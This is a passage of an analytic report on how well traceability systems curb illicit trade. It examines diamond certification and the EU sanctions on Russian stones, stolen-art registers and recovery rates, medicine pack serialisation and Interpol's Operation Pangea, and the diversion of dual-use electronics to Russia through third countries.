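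The evidence for certification is stronger in Sierra Leone. Its legal diamond exports rose from about $10 million in 2000 to about $127 million in 2004. The UN Security Council banned uncertified exports in July 2000, and the government introduced its own certificate that October. Legal exports had already reached about $42 million in 2002, so the Kimberley Process cannot explain the first part of the rise, though the earlier national certificate might.

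The end of the war is at least as good an explanation. The government regained the mining districts, dealers could travel, and a mechanised mine opened at Koidu. Some of the exported diamonds may also have come from outside Sierra Leone. Liberia was under a UN diamond embargo from 2001 to 2007, which gave its smugglers a reason to sell through Sierra Leone. Legal exports can rise because domestic smuggling has fallen or because laundering has increased, and the cause cannot be told from export totals alone. The Central African Republic now has the same problem. IPIS warns that Russian stones could leave the country as Central African exports, and that a surge that would normally arouse suspicion will now look like recovery.

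### Russian diamonds and the missing link

Russia mines more rough diamonds than any other country. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the G7 group of rich democracies and the European Union set out to exclude its diamonds from their markets. The Kimberley Process still certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free, so they needed another way to establish where a diamond came from. The table lists the stages of the EU restrictions, mostly from AWDC's *Update on the G7 Sanctions*, a guide from Antwerp's diamond trade body.

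| Date | Rule for diamonds entering the EU |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | Ban on imports from Russia and on diamonds of Russian origin |
| 1 March 2024 | Ban on Russian stones polished elsewhere, with documents on origin for stones of one carat or more |
| 1 September 2024 | Size threshold lowered to half a carat |
| 1 March 2025 | No more "mixed origin" certificates for rough stones: each must name every country of origin |
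| 24 April 2026 | Due-diligence statement legally required for polished stones |

The most ambitious part of the plan was a system for linking each polished diamond to the certified rough stone it came from. The EU planned to make this compulsory in September 2024, then postponed it to March 2025. A few days before that deadline, it postponed it again, to January 2026. Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* (2025) reports that the industry had said the technology was not ready, and that the EU wanted to settle how the system would be governed. The United States, the largest market for diamond jewellery, had never publicly committed to the March date.

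In April 2026 the EU settled for much less. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* keeps the phrase "traceability evidence" and still requires importers to show where their stones were mined. For polished stones, however, the only document it specifies is an importer's statement that they were not mined, processed or produced in Russia. AWDC had already told traders to attach such a statement from 1 January.

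Prosecutors can use a false statement if they later learn the truth, and a firm with a reputation to lose will question its suppliers more closely. But the importer usually knows only what a cutter in India has told him, and the cutter may know only what a dealer in Dubai told him. The statement makes someone responsible for the claim, but customs officers still cannot check it against the stone.

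The rules for rough stones are stricter. Importers must submit the stones to a designated authority for verification, with a certificate naming the countries where they were mined. This makes it harder to hide Russian stones under the label "mixed origin". But a certificate that lists Botswana, Canada and Angola doesn't show which stone came from which country, and it need not give the percentage from each.

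### Why polishing and mixing defeat tracing

Once a diamond's papers are lost, its origin is hard to trace. A cutter grinds away the outer surface, often with half the weight or more, and may saw one rough stone into two, so an expert can no longer recognise the stone by its shape, weight or skin. Chemical analysis helps less than it does with uranium, which keeps the isotopic proportions that linked the seizures in Bulgaria, France and Moldova. Diamond is nearly pure carbon, and no laboratory test can reliably identify the country an unknown polished stone came from.

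Mixing also hides smuggled diamonds in the paperwork. If a dealer adds 50 smuggled carats to 950 lawful ones and obtains a certificate for the lot, all 1,000 carats have the same papers. An inspector who discovers the fraud a year later would know that 5% of the parcel was illegal, but not which stones were smuggled.

Tracing a stone therefore requires someone to measure it before it is cut. Tracr, a register run by the mining company De Beers, records rough stones at the mine. Scanners can capture a stone's shape and the positions of its internal flaws, some of which survive polishing. A laboratory can then compare a polished diamond with the earlier scan to show that it came from a particular rough stone, however many dealers handled it in between. This is the only method described here that still works after stones have been both cut and mixed.

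The absence of a record proves much less unless nearly all lawful stones have one. Suppose a share q of the stones on offer are smuggled and unregistered, and a share k of the lawful stones are registered. The chance that an unregistered stone is smuggled is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − k))

If 1% of the stones are smuggled and 20% of the lawful ones are registered, an unregistered stone has only a 1.2% chance of being smuggled, so an officer has almost no reason to detain it. If 99% of the lawful stones are registered, the chance rises to 50%. A register covering one large producer helps honest sellers prove their claims, but enforcement needs a register that almost everyone joins. The Indian official who opened the New Delhi meeting proposed that members adopt digital certificates and tracing gradually and voluntarily.

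Cost makes it hard to register every stone, because scanning a cheap stone takes about as much work as scanning a valuable one of the same size. A $10 registration fee would add 3% to the price of an average one-carat rough diamond from Namibia, but it would be twice the value of one from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where rough diamonds average about $5 a carat. Registration is therefore most affordable for stones from large mining companies, whose origin is already the easiest to establish, and least affordable for those from scattered hand diggers.

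A register also depends on its first entry being accurate. If a smuggler brings a Central African stone to Cameroon and a dealer registers it there as local, every later check will confirm the false origin. Preventing this requires someone trustworthy to register stones at or near the mine. In the Central African Republic, that job would fall to the officials and licensed buyers through whom much of the smuggling already passes.

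Even a famous stone can disappear there. Weeks after the embargo ended, the authorities unveiled a 177-carat rough diamond (about 35 grams), one of the largest ever found in the country. *Captured Riches* (Behalal, De Koning and Dukhan, 2025) reports that it vanished in January 2025, and that a $5 million sale to a licensed South African trader collapsed the next month after Wagner's local leader intervened. There is no record that anyone legally exported it.

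## Traceability: stolen art and falsified medicines

A famous painting keeps its value only while people can recognise it, whereas cutting a rough diamond can remove the evidence of its origin. Stolen art can therefore show whether traceability alone makes a good hard to sell, even in an open market.

Famous works are hard to sell, but thieves keep stealing them. Since October 2025, thieves have taken French crown jewels from the Louvre, paintings by Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse from a museum near Parma, and two more Renoirs from the painter's house museum near Nice (Waterson, 2026, *Why are there so many museum heists?*; Roy, 2026, *Smash, grab and go*).

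Unlike artworks, packs of the same medicine look alike, so governments have made manufacturers print a unique code on each pack.

### How databases catch a stolen painting

Interpol's Stolen Works of Art Database is the largest public police list of stolen art, but it omits thefts that nobody reports. According to Oosterman's *Policing Art Crime*, the victim tells the local police, who pass the case to their country's National Central Bureau, the office that links national forces with Interpol. Detectives there decide whether to submit it. They are supposed to submit only works described using Object ID, a standard checklist of materials, measurements, inscriptions and other features, but they often submit very valuable works without it.

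The Art Loss Register, a private company, holds more than 700,000 entries and searches them on behalf of auction houses, dealers and insurers. It also uses Interpol's list, but Interpol rarely requests information from commercial databases because their entries are not police data. FBI staff say in a podcast that the FBI keeps a third list, limited to objects worth more than $5,000 that have a unique identifying feature.

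These lists help only when somebody searches them, which usually happens when the holder tries to sell. In September 2020 thieves took *Interior of a Collector's Cabinet*, a Flemish painting by Jan van Kessel the Elder and Abraham Willemsens, from a house in Ontario. Insurance Edge's *Art Loss Register Recovers Stolen Flemish Work* (2026) reports that the owner registered the loss and that the insurer AXA XL paid the claim, which gave it the right to the painting if it reappeared. In October 2023 staff at Sotheby's found the match in a routine check of the Art Loss Register. According to the art magazine Bonart, the person trying to sell the painting avoided questions about its history for about a year. The register did not announce the recovery until June 2026.

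Many works take much longer to surface.

| Work | Stolen | Recognised | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Kessel and Willemsens, private house in Ontario | 2020 | 2023 | Sotheby's, in a routine check |
| Portrait of St Francis, church in Teotihuacán, Mexico | 2001 | 2018 | A Mexico City auction house, in a routine check |
| Matisse's *Le Jardin*, Moderna Museet, Stockholm | 1987 | About 2012 | A dealer whom a Polish collector had asked about selling it |
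| Paintings from the Harwood Museum, New Mexico | About 1985 | By 2024 | A member of the public, after an auction house had sold them |

Art Loss Register's *Stolen for 24 Years, a Beloved Mexican Saint Finally Comes Home* adds that the portrait of St Francis spent seven years in police custody while the parties settled competing claims. In the Matisse case, Center for Art Law's *The Recovery of a Henri Matisse is a Victory* credits the dealer, Charles Roberts, who searched the register before going any further with the sale.

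The Harwood paintings got past the market's checks when a thrift store received them as a donation and sold them through the Scottsdale Art Auction in 2018, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Stolen paintings linked to retired couple who supposedly moonlighted as art thieves*. The museum's director learned of the theft only when an outsider emailed his findings. A search can find only losses that someone has recorded, and on sites where nobody searches, recognizing a stolen work depends on luck. When 27 woodblocks by the British artists Eric Ravilious and Tirzah Garwood, missing since the 1950s, appeared on eBay, family members spotted them, according to Art Loss Register's *Latest news*.

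Hiding a stolen painting costs almost nothing, so a thief can wait to sell it. Jake Archer, an agent on the FBI's art crime team, told Waterson that some stolen works disappear for generations because they are "just too hot to unload". Borders don't slow thieves much either, since Interpol found in 2016 that over 35% of recovered works had turned up in another country.

### Why stolen works fetch a tenth of their price

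Stolen art sells for an average of 7–10% of its open-market value, according to Bonnie Magness-Gardiner, who worked on art crime at the FBI and is cited in *The Science of Art Theft* (Clopés and Balcells, 2025). The Dutch art detective Arthur Brand puts the price at about 10%, and Octave Durham, who stole two Van Goghs from the Van Gogh Museum in Amsterdam in 2002, puts it at 2.5–5%, according to ArtsJournal's *How To Fence That Van Gogh You Stole*, which summarises a New York Times article. These figures are the impressions of people who know the trade, since nobody publishes a list of black-market sales.

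The discount is large because the buyer can't do much with the work. Where the law does not let a thief pass on good title, the owner or insurer can reclaim the painting whenever it reappears. Anyone the buyer shows it to may report him for a reward. Suppose a buyer plans to hide a painting for 25 years and then sell it openly. He wants an 8% annual return and expects a 50% chance that a check will stop the sale. If the painting's market price stays the same, he should pay 0.5 ÷ 1.08²⁵, or about 7%, of that price. The numbers are invented, but a long wait and a moderate risk are enough to produce a discount of this size.

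Stolen art can also be useful to criminals who never sell it. Thieves who stole a painting from the Galleria d'Arte Moderna in Piacenza, Italy, waited until they could no longer be prosecuted for the theft, then offered the painting's location in exchange for lighter sentences for other crimes. The gang that robbed the Green Vault in Dresden negotiated a similar deal. Such deals work only because the police can verify what they are getting back, so traceability takes away the thieves' market but also gives them something to bargain with.

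Even at 7% of a work's value, theft would pay well if buyers were easy to find. The 40 museum heists that Clopés and Balcells studied took works worth an average of €55.7 million, and 7% of that is €3.9 million for a team of about three. In the earlier condition for profitable theft, costs of 5% of the goods' value, here €2.8 million, would have wiped out most of this margin. Burglars don't spend that much on a break-in, and most of these thieves used little more than brute force or threats. Famous paintings are protected by the shortage of buyers at any price, which also exists for stolen uranium.

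Thieves often discover this too late for it to deter them. Clopés and Balcells think few thieves know the databases exist and many judge a painting's value by its auction price. Thieves may destroy a painting once they realise they can't sell it. After the 2012 theft of seven paintings from the Kunsthal in Rotterdam, the mother of one of the thieves burned them to protect her son. When police arrested the French thief Stéphane Breitwieser, his mother and girlfriend threw much of his collection into a canal.

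Stolen objects made of valuable materials are easier to sell because a thief can destroy what makes them recognisable and keep most of their value. Archer calls this "break-down" value. A jeweller can recut stones and melt a crown, much as a diamond cutter removes the outside of a rough stone. In 2025, thieves took a gold helmet some 2,500 years old from a Dutch museum. The authorities recovered it in 2026, but it would have been untraceable if it had been melted.

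### How much stolen art comes back

Most articles put the recovery rate for stolen art below 10%, a figure that seems to rest on little evidence. In Financial Advisor's *What happens to stolen art after a heist*, Magness-Gardiner estimates the FBI's rate at "below 10 percent", and another expert, Hendry, gives 2–3%, or perhaps 5% for valuable works. Neither estimate comes with a count of thefts. Later articles repeat them, and Roy takes them from a review of theft statistics by a website about locks.

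Clopés and Balcells found a far higher recovery rate. Owners got everything back in 44.7% of the museum heists, something in 15.8% and nothing in 39.5%. These percentages correspond to 17, 6 and 15 heists, so two of the 40 are missing from the calculation.

The sample over-represents heists in which the art was recovered. Clopés and Balcells searched Google and Google Scholar, mostly in English, for museum heists since 1990, and kept the details that several sources agreed on. A recovery brings a second round of news coverage, and often a trial, which makes the heist easier to find and document. Clopés and Balcells call the sample self-selected and warn against generalising from it. The cases are also not independent, because investigators believe one group of up to 16 thieves was behind at least six of them.

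Only a strong bias could explain the whole gap, however. If owners fully recovered their works after only 10% of museum heists, a heist with a full recovery would have to be about seven times as likely to enter the sample as any other. Thefts of works worth tens of millions of euros make the news whether or not the police find the works, so a bias that large is unlikely.

Part of the difference is probably real, and traceability is a good explanation for it. Museums have photographs of what they own, and all but one of the museums in the sample discovered the theft within a day. Works stolen from storage or a private basement may be missing for years before anyone notices, which gives the thief time to sell them before a register lists them. The two rates also measure different things, since Clopés and Balcells counted heists, which took seven objects on average, while the usual estimates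 appear to refer to individual works.

Even a 44.7% recovery rate is a poor measure of interdiction. Guards or police responded during the theft in only 7.5% of cases, and they stopped one raid before it began. Some recoveries also depended more on ordinary detective work than on a register. Oosterman reports that the Dutch police put at least 25 detectives on the Kunsthal case and ran several undercover stings with Romanian police.

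### Antiquities that nobody has recorded

A register can't list a vase a looter has just dug up. Nobody knew the vase existed until then, so nobody has photographed it or reported it missing. *Reevaluating Art Crime's Famous Figures*, a journal article on art-crime statistics, points out that looters also dig at sites archaeologists haven't yet discovered, so even the number of robbed sites is unknown.

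Fisman and Wei (2009), in *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling*, found a way to measure some of this trade. Most countries restrict the export of antiques, so a smuggler avoids declaring them or calls them cheap souvenirs when they leave. He has no such reason to lie on arrival in the United States, which charges no duty on antiques and can seize goods that an importer has declared falsely. American import records should therefore be close to the truth, and the exporting country's own records should fall short by roughly the amount that smugglers took out. For each country and year, Fisman and Wei calculated

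gap = log(1 + imports the US recorded) − log(1 + exports the country recorded)

If American customs recorded $10 million of antiques from a country that reported exporting $1 million, the gap in natural logarithms is about 2.3. If the two records agree, the gap is zero.

They did this for 162 countries between 1996 and 2005. The gap correlated at 0.52 with a survey-based index of corruption, and the link was stronger for countries with objects among the highlights of New York's Metropolitan Museum, their proxy for a rich supply of antiquities. Careless customs records could also produce such gaps, so they repeated the test on toys, which also enter the United States duty-free. The gap for toys had no relation to corruption. *Measuring size of illicit antiquities* (Illicit Cultural Property, 2007) reports that an earlier version of the study found the largest gaps for Syria, Iran, Egypt, Greece,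 Vietnam and Russia.

The gap is a rough measure. It includes old furniture that an owner exported without a permit as well as looted antiquities, and misses anything that smugglers also hid from American customs. A correlation of 0.52 means that corruption accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries.

American law helps explain why smugglers can declare these objects openly. It bars the import of stolen objects listed in the inventory of a foreign museum or public institution. For anything else, the country of origin must usually prove that the object came from its soil and that someone dug it up after a national law made such finds state property. Without a record, the country can rarely prove either. Archer says looters and dealers often also add a false ownership history.

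Acciai, Belloni and colleagues applied the same method to Italy for 1994–2023 in *What Trade Data Say About the Illicit Trafficking of Cultural Goods*. Trading partners regularly recorded more Italian antiques and art arriving than Italy recorded leaving, although Italy has strict export rules and a specialist police unit. The gap for paintings shrank with distance, as it would if shipping costs mattered, but the gap for archaeological objects hardly changed. This fits the earlier finding that transport costs barely affect smuggling once a good is valuable enough. Estimates of the size of the trade are much weaker. Fisman and Wei, like Acciai and colleagues, quote a range of $300 million to $6 billion a year.

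### Plutonium compared with Picasso

Foss (2017), an analyst at the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argued in *Plutonium and Picasso* that smugglers of nuclear material behave no differently from smugglers of drugs, weapons, people or fine art, and that lessons from one trade therefore apply to the others. He based this on what he called anecdotal evidence.

The comparison is older than his article. The RAND Corporation in 1979 and Sandia National Laboratories in 2015 studied high-value robberies to learn how thieves might attack a nuclear plant, because there were too few real attacks to study. Clopés and Balcells note that few of those robberies were art thefts, and that museums accounted for only two of Sandia's 23 cases. Both studies were about breaking in, where the comparison works best because museums and nuclear sites both have to protect small, valuable objects against insiders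 and armed gangs.

The comparison between stolen art and stolen nuclear material is less useful for what happens after the theft. Thieves struggle to sell either, but an art thief can keep a painting until the case goes cold or sell it to an innocent collector. Someone holding plutonium commits a crime for as long as he has it and can't sell it to an innocent buyer for anything near his asking price. Dealers can recognise a Picasso from a photograph, but identifying the source of seized uranium takes a laboratory and the cooperation of the country that made it.

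Stolen art and plutonium also differ in how quickly a register has to work. An owner who gets a painting back after 25 years has lost little except time. Governments control plutonium to prevent a weapon, so discovering a sale 25 years later would be too late. The record on stolen art is therefore encouraging about detecting illicit sales, but it gives little reason to expect the same methods to stop them.

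### A code on every pack

Since February 2019, rules under the European Union's Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011 have required manufacturers of prescription medicines to seal each pack against tampering and print a unique two-dimensional barcode on it. Manufacturers upload the codes to a central hub linked to national databases. When a pharmacist scans a pack to dispense it, the system checks that the code exists and is still active, then deactivates the code so that nobody can use it again. EMVO (2025), which runs the hub, says the system covers about 10 billion packs a year in 31 countries.

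A falsifier can copy a genuine code, but if both packs are scanned, the second will raise an alert, whether it is the copy or the genuine pack. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) reports that pharmacies and hospitals failed to check out 26% of packs in September 2023. At that rate, a genuine pack and a single copy would both be scanned about 55% of the time. Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update* reports that the check-out rate had risen to 90% by December 2025, which raises the chance to 81%. A falsifier who prints one code on hundreds of packs would almost certainly cause alerts at either rate.

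Codes should also make it harder to resell stolen medicine to pharmacies. CPHI Online's *European Medicines Agency Alerts EU Healthcare Professionals After Vials of Falsified Herceptin* describes a case from before the system existed, in which thieves were thought to have stolen vials of the cancer drug from places including Italian hospitals. Someone then tampered with the vials and put them back into the supply chain under false credentials. If the vials had carried codes that a hospital had already retired, the next pharmacist to scan them would have got an alert.

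It is hard to tell how much the codes have achieved. The European Medicines Agency recorded 30 potential cases of falsification between 2011 and 2016 and 11 confirmed cases from 2019 to 2024. These figures aren't comparable because the first includes cases that were only suspected. The European Commission concluded that no trend could be established, partly because member states classify cases differently. All the national authorities that answered its survey thought that the lawful supply chain had been safe before the codes were introduced, so a low number of fakes in pharmacies is weak evidence that the codes are keeping them out.

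The European system proves that a pack is genuine but doesn't record where it has been, while the American system is meant to do both. According to the FDA, the American medicines regulator, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires the firms that handle a pack to trace it electronically and exchange data about it. The strictest rules were due in November 2023, but the agency delayed enforcing some of them by a year, as Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement* reports. The FDA then exempted small pharmacies until November 2026.

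FDA has since extended the exemption for companies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians to 27 November 2027, according to its *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. In August 2026 the agency was still surveying these companies to find out whether they could exchange tracing data. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) describes their shortage of money and equipment. Nobody can yet measure what complete tracing achieves, 13 years after the law passed.

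### Buyers outside the pharmacy

The codes protect a buyer only if the supplier scans them. Most falsified medicines that European authorities detect are outside the lawful supply chain, often on unauthorised websites. A customer who orders pills by post has no access to the database and may never have seen the genuine pack. The parcels are small, so customs officers miss many of them. The EU requires lawful online pharmacies to display a common logo, but the logo is easy to copy. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Operation Pangea XVIII* (2026) warns that illegal sellers imitate official logos and that the agency can take only limited action against websites registered abroad.

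Some of these customers know they are buying outside the law. The national authorities told the Commission that falsifiers favour expensive medicines, such as cancer injections, and "lifestyle drugs" such as steroids and sexual enhancers, which many people buy online. Other products have no lawful version that could carry a code. Sellers offer muscle-growth peptides as "research chemicals", although no regulator has approved a dose.

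Operation Pangea, which Interpol has coordinated since 2008, targets this online trade. Interpol reports the results of the last two rounds in *Pharmaceutical crime operations* and *Global crackdown on illicit pharmaceuticals sees USD 15.5 million in seizures* (2026).

| | Pangea XVII | Pangea XVIII |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2024 to May 2025 | 10–23 March 2026 |
| Doses seized | About 50 million | 6.42 million |
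| Value | $65 million | $15.5 million |
| Value per dose | $1.30 | $2.41 |
| Doses seized per week | 1.9–2.9 million | 3.2 million |
| Arrests | 769 | 269 |

The number of doses seized fell by 87%, but the later operation lasted two weeks and the earlier one four to six months, so the number seized per week rose. That doesn't mean the trade grew, because the operation's focus also changes each time. In 2026 it was on East and Southern Africa, Central Asia and the Caribbean, and the Danish agency says its part was relatively small as a result.

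A few countries and hauls dominate the totals. Britain and Colombia made 56% of the 2026 seizures by number of doses. In Burkina Faso, a reported haul of 384,000 antibiotic capsules was equal to almost 90% of the country's total. The figures also don't fully agree. Interpol reports that Bulgarian authorities seized millions of mislabelled pills, ampoules and injectables at a steroid factory. Yet the worldwide total for steroids is 86,732, and Bulgaria isn't among the ten countries with the most seizures, the tenth of which seized only 109,748 doses.

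### How large the trade in fake medicines is

WHO's *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024) says that at least one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries is substandard or falsified, and that countries spend $30.5 billion a year on them. The one-in-ten figure dates from 2017 and is based on more than 100 published surveys, which covered 48,000 samples from 88 countries and found a combined failure rate of 10.5% (Infection Control Today, *1 in 10 Medical Products in Developing Countries Substandard or Falsified*). The surveys were not designed as a representative sample of those countries' medicines, and the WHO called the result only an indication of the scale.

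The WHO figure also combines substandard and falsified medicines. If a substandard medicine comes from a licensed factory with poor quality control, its code would be genuine and a pharmacist's scanner would accept it. Tracing could therefore remove only part of the 10.5%, and the estimate doesn't show how large a part.

The OECD and the EU's intellectual property office estimated that international trade in counterfeit medicines was worth up to $4.4 billion in 2016, or 0.84% of world trade in pharmaceuticals. They based the estimate on customs seizures in 2014–16, so, like the ivory figures, it depends on where officers looked. It excludes fakes made and consumed in the same country, which the OECD describes as a very large volume. It also covers only trade mark infringements, as the law firm Van Bael & Bellis notes, so a falsified medicine under an invented name would not count. The OECD's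 *Global trade in fake goods reached USD 467 billion* (2025), which summarises the two bodies' latest joint study, puts trade in all fakes at $467 billion in 2021 and says that medicines are becoming more common among them.

The WHO figure is about seven times the OECD's. Two weeks of trade would be worth about $1.2 billion using the WHO figure and $170 million using the OECD's, so the $15.5 million seized in Pangea XVIII would be 1.3% or 9% of that trade. Neither percentage is a usable interdiction rate, because the three sources define illicit medicines differently.

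### Who checks, and who has a reason to refuse

Traceability works only where someone has to check the item and has a reason to refuse it. An auction house meets both conditions. It sells a limited number of expensive works, so searching a register for each one costs little compared with the commission. It also has more to lose from selling a stolen painting, which could lead to a lawsuit, a refund and damage to its reputation, than from refusing one and losing a single sale.

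The law requires European pharmacists to check medicine packs, but the system gives them little reason to refuse one. Queirós reports that 0.08% of scans raised an alert in December 2025. If that rate applies to all 10 billion packs, there are about 8 million alerts a year. If each of the 11 confirmed cases since 2019 had involved 1,000 packs, there would have been about 2,200 fake packs a year. Even if every one of them raised an alert, only about one alert in 3,600 would involve a fake. The others come from scanner faults, errors in the data manufacturers upload and packs scanned twice.

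A pharmacist who refuses a pack that raises an alert therefore almost always denies a patient a genuine medicine. Some pharmacists told the Commission's researchers that they had stopped checking packs out because of the alerts, and in March 2024 six member states still allowed pharmacies to dispense packs that had raised one. Alerts fell by 56% between January 2023 and December 2025. Reducing them further would probably improve enforcement more than adding information to the code. The same may be true of the serial numbers on AI chips if officials ever check them routinely.

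Dealers in unrecorded antiquities have no records to check them against, and American law puts the burden of proving theft on the country of origin. People who order medicines online are even less likely to refuse untraceable goods, because many of them want a drug that a pharmacist would not sell them without a prescription.

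## Dual-use electronics sold to Russia

Nobody tracks an ordinary microcontroller after its first sale. The same chip can run a washing machine or steer a drone, and a customs officer cannot tell from the chip how it will be used. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several other countries banned the sale of such parts to Russia, but parts from their companies kept turning up in Russian missiles. Economists know more about this trade than about most smuggling because dozens of governments publish customs records of what crossed their borders and at what price.

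### Why sellers lose sight of the parts

Chipmakers sell much of their output to large distributors, which supply electronics manufacturers, smaller distributors and brokers, some of whom resell their surplus. A diverted part typically goes from a distributor to a trading company outside the sanctioning coalition, often in Hong Kong, Turkey or Central Asia, and then to a Russian importer. Each seller knows its own customer but has to take that customer's word about the next buyer. Many of the sales need no licence, because American rules let firms ship low-grade components freely to most countries.

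Most chips carry a part number and a production batch code but no individual serial number. If investigators find a chip in a crashed missile, the manufacturer may be able to identify the distributor that received the batch, but that distributor may have split it among dozens of buyers.

The lawful trade is also much larger than the diverted trade. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a study from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, found that Russia took an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports of sensitive parts even before the war. China buys so many that re-exports to Russia would not be noticeable in the totals. If 1% of a distributor's orders were bound for Russia, and its checks flagged 90% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 15% of the flagged orders would be diversions. Refusing every flagged order would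 block more than five legitimate orders for each diversion.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, asks sellers to take extra steps when selling goods in nine of the most sensitive product categories. *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes a sample form on which the customer certifies information about the transaction. A trading company set up to deceive will sign the form, so the signature, like the importer's statement on polished diamonds, mostly helps prosecutors afterwards.

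### How the coalition chose its priority parts

The coalition could not police every component, so the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up the Common High Priority List. It covers types of foreign parts that investigators in Ukraine found when they dismantled captured and crashed weapons, along with other goods Russia needs to develop or make such weapons. The UK government first published its *Common High Priority Items list* (2023) in May of that year and later had it translated into Russian, Turkish, Mandarin, Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh and Uzbek, the languages of likely transit countries.

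The list now has 50 six-digit codes from the Harmonized System, the classification that customs services use worldwide. BIS points out that every exporter, shipper and freight forwarder knows these codes, so a bank or haulier can check a consignment without understanding electronics.

| Tier | Goods | Reason for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Critical to precision-guided weapons, few makers, no Russian production |
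| 2 | Wireless, satellite navigation and passive electronic parts | Russia may make some but prefers coalition goods |
| 3 | Other electronics, bearings and optical parts | Found in weapons, but with more suppliers |
| 4 | Machine tools and equipment for making and testing electronics | Needed to produce weapons |

A single customs code covers processors and controllers of very different price and power, whether the buyer makes toys or missiles. Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), adds in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (2026) that smugglers can declare a banned product under the code of a permitted one, and that customs officers struggle to prove the declaration false. Simola therefore favours banning more goods, which would leave smugglers fewer permitted codes to use.

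### Finding rerouted trade in customs data

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so most researchers use other countries' reported exports to it. They look for third countries that started importing more of a product from the coalition and exporting more of it to Russia. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) found this pattern early. EU exports to Russia dropped sharply after March 2022, while EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose, especially for sanctioned goods. All three are in a customs union with Russia.

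When Western firms lose a market they sell more elsewhere, and Russia turns to new suppliers, so both flows could grow without anyone breaking the rules, and a matched rise does not prove diversion. In *Dodging Trade Sanctions*, Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025) tried to remove this effect by comparing exports before and after the invasion, from countries friendly to Russia and from neutral ones, and to Russia and to other destinations, all at once. Friendly countries became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export a given priority product to Russia, and coalition countries became about 4 percentage points more likely to sell such products to the friendly countries.

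Scheckenhofer and colleagues also had direct records of re-exports from Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan. The equivalent rise was 13.5 points in 2022 but only 1.7 points in 2023, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The smaller rise is consistent with tighter enforcement in 2023, but the records cover three small economies and would miss traders who moved to another country.

Researchers disagree about how much of the new trade is rerouted Western goods. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) found only limited evidence that goods went from the EU to Russia through countries friendly to Russia. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) found that rerouting explained almost all of the growth in Russia's imports of sanctioned goods from friendly countries, and that about two-thirds of the growth was goods made in sanctioning countries.

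Egorov and colleagues have the better data for this question. They used Russian customs records up to the end of 2023, which give both the country that shipped a product and the country that made it. Ito's method tracks products only once they leave the EU, so it misses American and Japanese goods, and chips that Western firms make in Asia and sell from there. Those chips matter most for weapons. A KSE study summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024) examined almost 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons. Nearly all came from companies based in the coalition, which mostly made them offshore. The components reached Russia through distributors in places such as China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

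### How much still arrives

The ban on direct sales worked almost completely. By November 2023 the EU's exports of priority and economically critical goods to Russia were worth 2% of their pre-war value, according to EconPol (2024). It is harder to establish how much of this trade other suppliers replaced. Some Russian buyers had also prepared. Dutch shipments of integrated circuits to Russia rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million in December of that year.

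Russia's imports of priority goods fell to well under half of their pre-war value after the invasion, then partly recovered in late 2022 as Chinese firms stepped in. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%, according to the second edition of the KSE tracker (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026). Total imports had still not returned to their pre-war value by late 2025, when the tracker's figures end.

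Other studies report a much fuller recovery. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a brief from the French research centre CEPII, found that other suppliers had fully replaced Western sales for 73% of priority products by 2023. *Monitoring the Impact of Sanctions on the Russian Economy* (Astrov, Teti and colleagues, 2024) put Russia's 2023 supply of high-priority items at between 60% and 170% of 2021 levels.

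| Study | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | Direct imports from sanctioning countries, to end of 2023 | Down 55% on average, 72% by the end |
| Egorov and colleagues | All imports of sanctioned products, by any route | Down 27% |
| Risinger and colleagues | 50 priority codes, in dollars | Down by more than half |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Some 800 dual-use products, 2021 to 2023, in dollars | Up 40%, from $37.8 billion to $52.9 billion |

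These results conflict less than they seem to. The longer dual-use list includes machinery and chemicals that Chinese firms make themselves, and its totals are in dollars, so they rise when prices do. The 73% figure gives each product equal weight, so a minor type of bearing counts as much as processors. The KSE figures are probably too low, because exporters have reasons to hide sales to Russia and because the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of the priority goods in 2023, does not publish the necessary data. The estimate of a 27% fall is the most reliable, since it uses Russian records and compares sanctioned with unsanctioned products, but it does not cover the years after 2023.

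The results by tier are a useful test of value density. Integrated circuits weigh the least for their price of any goods on the list and should be the easiest to smuggle, yet Russia has had the most trouble replacing them. Hong Kong became its main source of circuits but supplied much less than the Netherlands alone once did. Machine tools, which can weigh tonnes, are the only tier in which Russian imports rose. For bearings and optical parts, Risinger and colleagues think imports have probably declined little, partly because of supplies from Malaysia, Thailand and Kazakhstan. The difference is whether anyone outside the coalition makes the goods. Chinese factories make machine tools, while few firms anywhere can make substitutes for the best Western processors.

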